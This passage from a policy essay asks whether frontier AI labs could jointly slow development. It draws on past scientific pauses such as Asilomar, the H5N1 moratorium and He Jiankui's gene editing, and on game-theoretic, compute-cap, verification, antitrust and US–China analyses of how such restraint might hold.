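However, American research sped up behind the secrecy and ended in the atomic bomb. The physicists had kept their results from their enemies without limiting their own work, which makes 1940 a better precedent for a lab that hides a dangerous method than for one that pauses. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

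### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, held back alone. His student Janet Mertz planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment because he could not be sure it was safe. Other researchers hardly waited, and by the summer of 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, had worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog DNA in *E. coli*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Cohen and Boyer later received the patents on the technique.

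A joint pause went better. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Many scientists protested, but both the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg's *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) describe the pause as "universally observed". Berg organised the pause and nobody inspected the laboratories, so these accounts are not quite proof that everyone complied.

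Taking part required little sacrifice. Researchers could continue most of their other work, and the letter proposed an international conference early in 1975 to decide what to do next. About 90 Americans and 60 scientists from 12 other countries attended the conference at Asilomar, California (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). They agreed to resume the paused work under strict rules, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in mid-1976. The NIH paid for most of this research in the United States and could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the rules.

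Scientists also had reason to fear stricter rules than the NIH's. On the day the NIH issued its rules, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

Restraint became harder once people saw how much money they could make. Stanford applied for its patent in November 1974, during the pause, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. Several groups then raced to copy the gene for insulin. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, put the rat version of the gene into a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the results for several weeks before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the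 NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which the rules did not cover, and won the race in 1978.

The pause slowed the field only briefly, and the feared dangers never appeared. It therefore shows that scientists can hold back when unsure of a danger, but not that doing so prevented a disaster. Berg doubted that the same approach would work on later controversies, which he described as "often beset with economic self-interest".

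### Influenza

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that could help others repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). A month later 39 researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012). The pause covered research that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals.

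The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. After almost eight months, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* argued that scientists who had their governments' approval should resume the work. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, by Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, declared the pause over in January 2013, although some countries had not yet settled their safety conditions. No signatory is known to have broken the pause.

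The researchers were in a good position to cooperate. Few laboratories had the secure facilities for this work, public money paid for most of it, and nobody was about to sell a product. Both journals published the disputed studies in full within months, so the two teams still received credit for them. The pause also gave the researchers time to defend their work to a worried public.

The next restriction came from a funder, the United States government. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at its laboratories, it stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with existing grants to pause such work. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted ten. Case-by-case review replaced it in December 2017. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter et al., 2016) includes the funding pause among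 events that seem to suggest scientists cannot regulate themselves, but concludes from the history of recombinant DNA that self-regulation is feasible.

A funder can stop work that researchers would not give up voluntarily, but only work that it pays for. It also has to decide exactly which work to stop. The NIH judged that a project making hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the pause, and critics still dispute that decision.

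### Genome-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, and therefore of any descendants. By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made editing cheap enough for many laboratories to try. That March two groups of scientists, one of which included Berg, published appeals for restraint. In December an international summit called it irresponsible to make edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed.

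In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A few American scientists had known of his plans but had not made them public. A Chinese court later found that He had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison.

He Jiankui could easily keep his embryo editing secret because it needed only a small team and a fertility clinic. The appeals for restraint had no fixed end date, and none of their supporters could cut off his funding. Most scientists gave up little by complying, since the technique was not ready for patients anyway, but a single scientist who disagreed was enough for the appeals to fail.

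The breach did not start a race. Apart from a third child from He's own project, no further births of edited babies have become public. Rivals had nothing to gain by catching up, because He's work led to disgrace and a prison sentence and opened no market. A grim trigger, under which one breach ends everyone's restraint, therefore describes this case poorly. It would fit AI better, since a lab that breaks a pause may take its rivals' customers. Genome editing could also become more commercial. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

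### How much do scientists hurry when they have rivals?

Joliot feared being beaten to publication. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured how this fear affects research in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public database records when scientists collected their data and when they deposited the finished structure. It also includes a score for how well each structure fits the data, so Hill and Stein could measure quality without relying on opinion.

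They studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the database. They measured each project's potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite a paper on the protein, based on what scientists knew about it beforehand. They compared university and company scientists' projects near the top of this scale (the 90th percentile) with those near the bottom (the 10th).

- The high-potential projects were about 60% more likely to end up in a race with another team.
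- Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on a typical time of 1.8 years.
- Their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Because important proteins might be harder to work on, Hill and Stein used a comparison group of publicly funded teams whose mission was to map many proteins, and which published only about a fifth of their structures. These teams had much less reason to care about being first, and they spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but by less. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two groups to competition, which they estimate made work on high-potential projects more than four months faster and lowered its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

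They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine that a rival was almost certainly doing the same project said they would finish it in 11 months, while those told that a rival was unlikely said 17 months. The first group scored only 3.4% lower on a quality index based on their answers about checks such as repeating key experiments. People may not like to admit in a survey that they would skip checks, and the database suggests a larger loss of quality. Scientists in other fields gave broadly similar answers.

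Scientists hurried this much even though coming second does limited damage. In an earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, although the winners got more attention. If such a small prize can take months off a project, it is not surprising that AI companies competing for billions of dollars hurry too.

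The publicly funded teams also show that research need not be slow without a race. They deposited their structures about a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely stopped to write a paper. But they had no reason to rush the most important projects more than others. That is encouraging for AI safety, where the most important projects are also the most dangerous.

Other scientists later redid many of the rushed structures, recovering about three quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repair work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Rushing therefore mostly wastes money in structural biology, but there may be no chance to redo an AI system that has escaped control.

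### When restraint held

The table compares the scientists' own attempts with the position of frontier AI labs. (It leaves out the funding pause of 2014, which the scientists did not choose.)

| | Few groups? | Could they see each other? | Commercial stakes | Promised end? | Who could enforce it? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes, two | Poorly | Some | No | Nobody | No |
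| Fission, 1940 (publication only) | Fairly few | Yes, through the committee | Low | Yes, later publication | Journals | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | No, dozens | Fairly well | Low at first | Yes, a conference | NIH | Yes |
| Influenza, 2012 | Yes | Fairly well | Low | Yes, 60 days at first | Funders and governments | Yes |
| Genome editing, 2015 | No | Poorly | Low | No | Nobody, in practice | One known breach |
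| Frontier AI, 2026 | Yes, for now | Partly | Very high | Only for short delays | No funder so far | – |

Having few groups seems to matter less than one might expect, since the attempt with only two groups failed and the one with dozens succeeded. Restraint held when the groups could see each other, knew roughly when the pause would end, and depended on someone who could punish a breach. Low commercial stakes helped, but they did not stop He Jiankui.

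The number of groups is the only condition that frontier AI clearly meets. Outside evaluators now work inside some labs, so the work is partly visible. Anthropic's six-week delay has a planned end, but most proposals for a longer slowdown depend on safety milestones that nobody can date. The labs get their money from investors and customers, who are unlikely to do what the NIH did. The commercial stakes are also far higher than in any of the other cases. Frontier AI is a bad candidate for another Asilomar by the standard of Berg's warning.

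Five cases are too few to determine which condition matters most, especially since several conditions usually occur together. The cases are also not a random sample, since they are famous because scientists argued about them in public. Experiments that scientists quietly decide not to do rarely leave a record. Historians know about Berg's decision in 1971 mainly because of the controversy that followed.

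People overlook even large successes. Time's *Doomsday* described the 1974 appeal as the first self-policing of this kind since physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing in 1939, but omitted the more successful censorship of 1940. In 2012 a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu*, called suspensions of biomedical research "almost unheard of". Restraint may therefore be more common than this record suggests, but secret breaches also go unrecorded. He Jiankui's breach became known only because he wanted the credit.

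The pauses of 1974 and 2012 were also narrow. Biologists gave up a few types of experiment and kept their careers, their grants and most of their research. A general halt to capabilities research would take away much of what a frontier lab does. A pause limited to one especially dangerous activity, such as letting AI systems develop their successors without close human supervision, would be more like the pauses that held. But that activity may also give a lab its biggest advantage, unlike the experiments on making bird flu spread between ferrets.

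## What arrangements would make restraint hold?

Frontier labs could create for themselves some of the conditions that helped pauses in other fields to hold, and governments could impose others.

### A promise that binds only if everyone signs

The prisoner's dilemma between two labs also arises with three. A lab still loses 4 by holding back, and each lab that holds back lowers the risk by an amount worth 3 to every lab. If all three hold back, each gets 9 − 4 = 5. If only two do, they get 2 each and the third gets 6. Each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do.

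*The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes two obstacles to cooperation in a case like this, using the example of a town that has to build a dike. People may stay at home because they fear that too few others will come and their work will be wasted, or because they expect the others to build it without them. An *assurance contract* removes the first obstacle, because a promise to help takes effect only if enough people make it. If the contract needs everyone's signature, it also removes the second, because anyone who refuses to sign will have no dike to free-ride on.

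A pledge that needs all three labs would therefore give each of them 5 if they all signed. But signing probably costs a little even if the pledge fails, say 0.1 in legal work and investor concern. A lab that expects a rival to refuse will therefore refuse too, so mutual refusal is also an equilibrium. Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* removes that equilibrium by having a sponsor pay a refund bonus to everyone who signed if the pledge fails. Suppose a foundation offers a bonus of 0.5.

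| One lab's payoff | Both others sign | At least one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Signs an ordinary assurance contract | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Signs with a refund bonus | 4.9 | 0.4 |

With the bonus, signing is better whatever the others do. In theory all three sign and the foundation pays nothing.

In crowdfunding experiments by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, bonuses that encouraged early contributions nearly doubled the share of campaigns that succeeded. Sponsors have to pay in about a third of cases, according to the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*.

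The bonus cannot win over a lab that would lose from joint restraint, such as one whose leaders think the danger is tiny. That lab would sign only to collect the bonus, and only if it was sure the pledge would fail. A sponsor also has to guess how much each lab values restraint. In Tabarrok's example, where values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, a sponsor who cannot see them and wants the largest profit gets the project built only half the time.

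A more serious problem is that the table assumes B and C go back to racing if A refuses. But B and C would get 2 each by signing a new pledge without A, and A would then get 6. If A foresees this, it refuses. The original pledge works only if B and C can convince A that they will not sign one without it.

### Why large gains can make for small agreements

Scott Barrett studied this problem in treaties, which no outside authority can enforce. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994) found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) found that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation falls as the total gain from cooperation rises, and that for some problems even three countries are too many.

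In the three-lab example, let *c* be what a lab gives up by holding back and *v* the benefit each lab gets from one lab's restraint. A group of *k* members that decides jointly will hold back if *kv* is at least *c*. The stable group is the smallest one that meets this condition, because any extra member could leave without changing what the others do.

With *c* = 4 and *v* = 3, two labs gain by holding back even without the third, so the third races. If *v* is only 1.5, two labs would lose by holding back without the third. Each of the three knows that the agreement will collapse if it leaves, so all three stay. But each lab then gains only 0.5, compared with the 5 it would gain from full cooperation at *v* = 3. With ten labs and *v* = 3, still only two hold back, and the labs together get a fifth of what they would get if all ten did.

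Barrett concludes that getting countries to join an agreement is harder than getting them to comply, since a threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving will also stop it from cheating. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade between members and non-members. The version of the Kyoto climate agreement that Barrett examined had no such penalty. For AI, the nearest equivalent to a trade sanction is probably denying access to advanced chips, which few companies can make.

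Barrett's result applies only partly to labs. If the law allows them to cooperate, companies in one country can sign a contract that courts will enforce, so the contract does not need to enforce itself. The result also assumes that each lab's restraint adds the same benefit. If the danger follows the weakest-link rule, two labs gain nothing by holding back when the third does not, so their threat to resume racing is believable.

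### If everyone knew where the danger began

Countries also find it easier to cooperate when they all know that crossing a certain threshold would bring catastrophe. In Barrett's theory, if avoiding that catastrophe is worth much more than it costs, "nature herself enforces an agreement" (*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*).

Suppose three labs would each lose 20 in a catastrophe, which they can avoid by supplying a total of 12 units of restraint. A lab gives up 1 for each unit it supplies. If each supplies 4, none wants to supply less, because it would save at most 4 and lose 20. Now suppose the total needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. One more unit then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to the lab that supplies it, less than the 1 it gives up. No lab supplies any, although each unit would be worth 1.5 to the three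 together.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this in an experiment. When players knew where the threshold was, they were almost certain to avoid it, even if they did not know how bad crossing it would be. When they did not know where it was, cooperation collapsed. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg then varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Players avoided the threshold when the range was narrow and failed to when it was wide, with a sharp change near the width that theory predicts. In the example with the labs, that width is 20 units, where the last unit is worth exactly what it costs.

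This is a problem for AI, because nobody knows at what capability the danger begins. Better measurements of danger could therefore help labs cooperate, even if they showed the average risk to be no higher than people had thought. Governments could also set a clear threshold themselves. The American think tank IFP proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research and encouraging companies to shift resources to other work once they pass one. But an official threshold deters labs less than a known danger point would, because a lab that slightly exceeds it will probably find that nothing terrible happens. Someone therefore has to penalise labs that exceed it.

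### Ostrom's eight conditions

Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that people had managed jointly for a long time with ones where joint management had failed. In Alanya, Turkey, for example, fishers drew lots for named fishing spots each September and then moved one spot along each day. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot had a strong reason to chase intruders away. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom listed eight conditions that most of the lasting arrangements shared.

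| Condition | Frontier labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly met: there are few labs, but newcomers can enter |
| Rules that suit local conditions and divide burdens fairly | Not met: no rule on speed exists |
| Users help to make the rules | Partly met: labs discuss standards, but most people who share the danger have no say |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly met: outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
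| Penalties that start small and grow | Not met: the White House Accord has no penalties |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Not met |
| Authorities let users organise themselves | Doubtful, because of competition law |
| Local arrangements nested in larger ones | Barely met: no body links American and Chinese labs |

The lack of small penalties may matter most. A lab that catches a rival cheating can complain or start racing again, which endangers everyone. A milder penalty would be easier to carry out and would do less harm if the accusation was wrong. For instance, a lab that gained a month by cheating might have to delay its next large training run by two months.

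Authorities can give users the power to make rules, as well as leave them alone. Barrett notes that national legislation had given the Alanya fishers' cooperative its authority before the cooperative wrote its rules. Ostrom's communities also had time to learn from their mistakes, since one bad season rarely ruined a fishery for good, but labs may not have that time.

### Sharing the prize

Labs would have less reason to hurry if winning were worth less. Under a *windfall clause*, companies promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profits they make from AI. Bova and colleagues add this promise to the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman race, in which a team's enmity, *e*, measures how much it minds losing. The promise reduces enmity to

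*e* × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *tw*)

Here *t* is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away, and *w* is how much the teams dislike the use of the money, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

When the leader is ahead by 0.3 in capability, *e* = 1 and every team's capability is public, the chance of disaster is 70% without a clause requiring the winner to donate part of the prize. If the winner donates half to causes the teams mostly like (*w* = 0.2), the chance falls to 46%. If it donates 80%, the leader can maintain full safety and the chance falls to zero. If the teams see no value in the donations, the clause doesn't lower the chance of disaster, whatever share is donated.

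Gan's model of three racing labs gives a less encouraging result. Gan calculates that if the winner's prize falls from three times the value of the business each lab keeps to the same value, the labs cut research from 50% to 8% of their compute, and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. Dividing the money among the labs would help more than giving it to outsiders, since the losers would then have more to protect. By Gan's formula, if the labs shared the money, each would accept another month's delay that cut the hazard by 3.25%, compared with 4.5% if the money went to outsiders and 8.25% with no sharing.

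Bova and colleagues suggest getting firms to join through an assurance contract, under which the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. They find that firms gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous, and that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. Enforcing the winner's commitment is harder, because a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Even ordinary commercial pressure can undo such a commitment. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money in 2019 and removed the cap when it reorganised in 2025. A clause that covers only extreme profits would also not affect everyday competition for customers.

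### Capping research compute

A common limit on speed, by contrast, slows every lab at once and leaves their chances of winning unchanged. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project have made one of the most concrete proposals. Companies would log every job that runs on their chips, classify each by whether it helps make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. Regulators, or the companies jointly, could then cap the share used for capabilities research.

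Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap starting in January 2027 to cause a year's delay. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something stronger. Gan's formulas suggest a smaller effect if the cap begins with the takeoff period. That period would then last about 25 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to between 52% and 66%.

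A lab could evade the cap by hiding chips, training on the data it collects from customers, or calling capabilities research "safety". Larsen and Dean would count a job as capabilities work if it helps capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. That closes a loophole but discourages some useful safety research. The AI Futures Project has suggested avoiding the labeling problem by having companies spend at least a quarter of their compute on research whose code and results they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capabilities work would pay for all of it and share the benefit with every rival. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published research, making it less relevant to their strongest models.

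A constant compute cap also gains most of its extra time early, when models are less dangerous and less useful for safety research. The AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and require it to stay below a limit, for example 1% a month. This would reward a company for choosing a safer method as well as for slowing down. A compute cap is cruder but harder to abuse, because companies would press assessors for low risk estimates and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

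### Why a pause gets harder to police

Any limit on the speed of AI development depends on detecting cheating. Compute is well suited to inspection because outsiders can measure it and only a few companies have much of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. But if compute keeps growing during a pause, cheating becomes more dangerous.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two countries that agree to stop capabilities research for 36 months. The leader is six months ahead. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep installing chips, so a secret project that started later would run faster, even though neither country's best model has changed.

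In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, and 1 if it does. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. When there is less time to discover cheating, inspections have to be more intensive to keep that chance at 32%.

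| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5, which is what it gains from cooperating. The cost passes that figure at month 18.9, after which the agreement is no longer self-sustaining. If both countries also commit to the same verified safety research, cooperation is worth more to them and can last until month 25.5. Halving the monitoring cost instead extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

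These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, and they change a lot under other choices. With the much higher risks of Gan's own takeoff scenario, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart a race that would probably end in catastrophe, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement works only from month 6.1, when safety research has made a race more survivable, until month 10.4. Even when monitoring is just enough to deter cheating, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, so a government that cared more about security than average payoffs would want far stricter inspections.

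Closely matched rivals have less time to react. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for an agreement to work at the baseline cost of monitoring. Rival American labs are in a similar position, although inspectors can get into their data centres more easily than into a foreign state's.

If the agreement also froze the stock of chips, the dates would not run out in this way, because a secret project would gain no speed from waiting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would not freeze the stock but would have governments locate existing chips and track new ones. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that several existing models exceeded. Anyone with chips equivalent to more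 than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds that three racing labs would choose the common rule's slow pace if they published every capabilities finding immediately, and the proof is short. Each lab has a one in three chance of the prize however much research it does, because all three arrive together. Suppose one lab makes a cut in research that would delay everyone by a month if all three made it. Alone, it delays the shared frontier by a third of a month. The lab loses 0.25%/3 to discounting, a third of the loss from a full month's delay, and reduces the hazard by *V*/3, where *V* is the reduction from a full month's delay. It therefore accepts the cut whenever *V* is at least 0.25%, which is the common rule's condition.

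Publication makes the prize independent of speed, but this is only part of why it reduces capabilities research. If labs kept separate frontiers and speed earned no prize, each lab would still ignore most of the danger it created for the others and would devote 0.33% of its compute to capabilities research. With full publication, each would devote 0.06%.

Real releases fall short of this because labs publish late, keep some research private and cannot keep the findings from foreign rivals. A three-month head start alone would raise a lab's chance of the prize from 33.3% to 38.5%, which would give it a reason to hurry again. Labs also cannot take back methods they have published, so the proof is more useful as evidence of how much the race depends on secrets than as a guide to what labs should release.

 

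### Why the White House Accord would not slow the race

The Accord's controls and audits do not limit speed, so a racing lab in Gan's model will still accept another month's delay only for a hazard reduction of at least 8.3%.

The audits can still lower the risk by making labs put more effort into safety. Suppose they raise every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. The labs would be much safer at the same speed, but each month of delay would then prevent less harm, so they would speed up and put all of the remaining 75% into capabilities research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if the labs made the same safety effort under a common rule on speed. Turning the Accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would leave this gap.

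Gan's model may understate the Accord's strength because its labs choose their speed only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can pace together only if each learns quickly when a rival speeds up. Auditors could make that possible by reporting training runs promptly, even though the Accord does not regulate pace. However, the Accord does not require companies to publish audit results, so rivals may not see the information they would need to respond.

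### Is it legal for competitors to slow down together?

An agreement among American labs to pause might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts could treat a joint pause this way, because it is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

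Safety might not be accepted as a defence even if a court listened.

 

In a 1978 case, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A lab that lost an antitrust suit over a pause could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state governments and customers could sue even if federal officials approved of the pause.

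The legal risk depends on the design of the arrangement. A lab that pauses alone is fairly safe because it has made no agreement. Labs that sign separate contracts with one auditor, who tells each of them when to stop, face an intermediate risk. A formal pact carries the most risk. Felstead points out that the commitments, verification and penalties that make a pact work are also evidence of an illegal agreement. An assurance contract among labs has the same problem.

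Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle. If a law required every lab to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Failing that, officials could explain which safety agreements they would judge by their benefits and harms. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that the Justice Department's antitrust chief has said he is open to "creative solutions" but will keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration. Guidance would not bind state governments or private plaintiffs, so a law would be much safer for the labs.

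Courts have good reason for their suspicion, because labs that meet to discuss pauses could also discuss prices, and a limit on research could protect the companies already ahead. In March 2026 a White House official called it a blessing that at least five frontier labs kept overtaking each other, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

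Capping the share of compute each lab can use for research could keep the labs in their current order. If a leader has 100 units of compute and a newcomer has 20, a 15% cap allows them 15 and 3. The newcomer can no longer make up for having less compute by putting nearly all of it into research. Exempting labs below a certain capability would avoid this, but the newcomer could then use up to 20 units for research and outpace the leader until it reached the threshold. The exemption therefore has to end before the newcomer reaches the frontier, and the newcomer has to know this in advance. Requiring leaders to use more compute to serve customers would also help, since customers would get more service from existing models while they waited for better ones.

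### China and the next newcomer

Rosenbacke and colleagues report Amodei's view that the need to keep a lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down. Gan's two-country model supports this view. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. If the leader alone adopts the pace that would be best for its own labs without a foreign rival, the follower overtakes it after about 14 months. But the leader can use its lead to lower the global risk to 41% by putting 5% of its compute into capabilities research and 25% into safety throughout the takeoff period.

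The choice of rule matters more when a rival is racing. In Gan's model, a ceiling on monthly risk, the kind of rule the AI Futures Project would ideally like, lowers the risk posed by the leader's own labs from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up and have its own very capable but less safe system. A rule that makes labs do research with older models raises the global risk to 87% for the same reason. Governments that cannot get China to join should therefore be wary of rules that put most of the delay near the end, even though late delay is the most valuable kind when everyone takes part.

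A different advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer. A 12-month pause lowers the global risk to 29% if the leader pauses alone and to 27% if both countries pause. But the leader cannot pause alone for longer without losing its lead, whereas a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish the takeoff safely also ends the danger from the other. If the follower carries on even then, the risk with a 24-month joint pause is 79%, so an agreement would also have to cover what happens after the pause.

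Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between only the United States and China would delay superintelligence for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and imposing economic sanctions on those that refuse. Their draft also restricts research on better training methods, because each improvement lets a smaller and harder-to-find group of chips produce a dangerous model. Inspectors would find this research much harder to police than chips.
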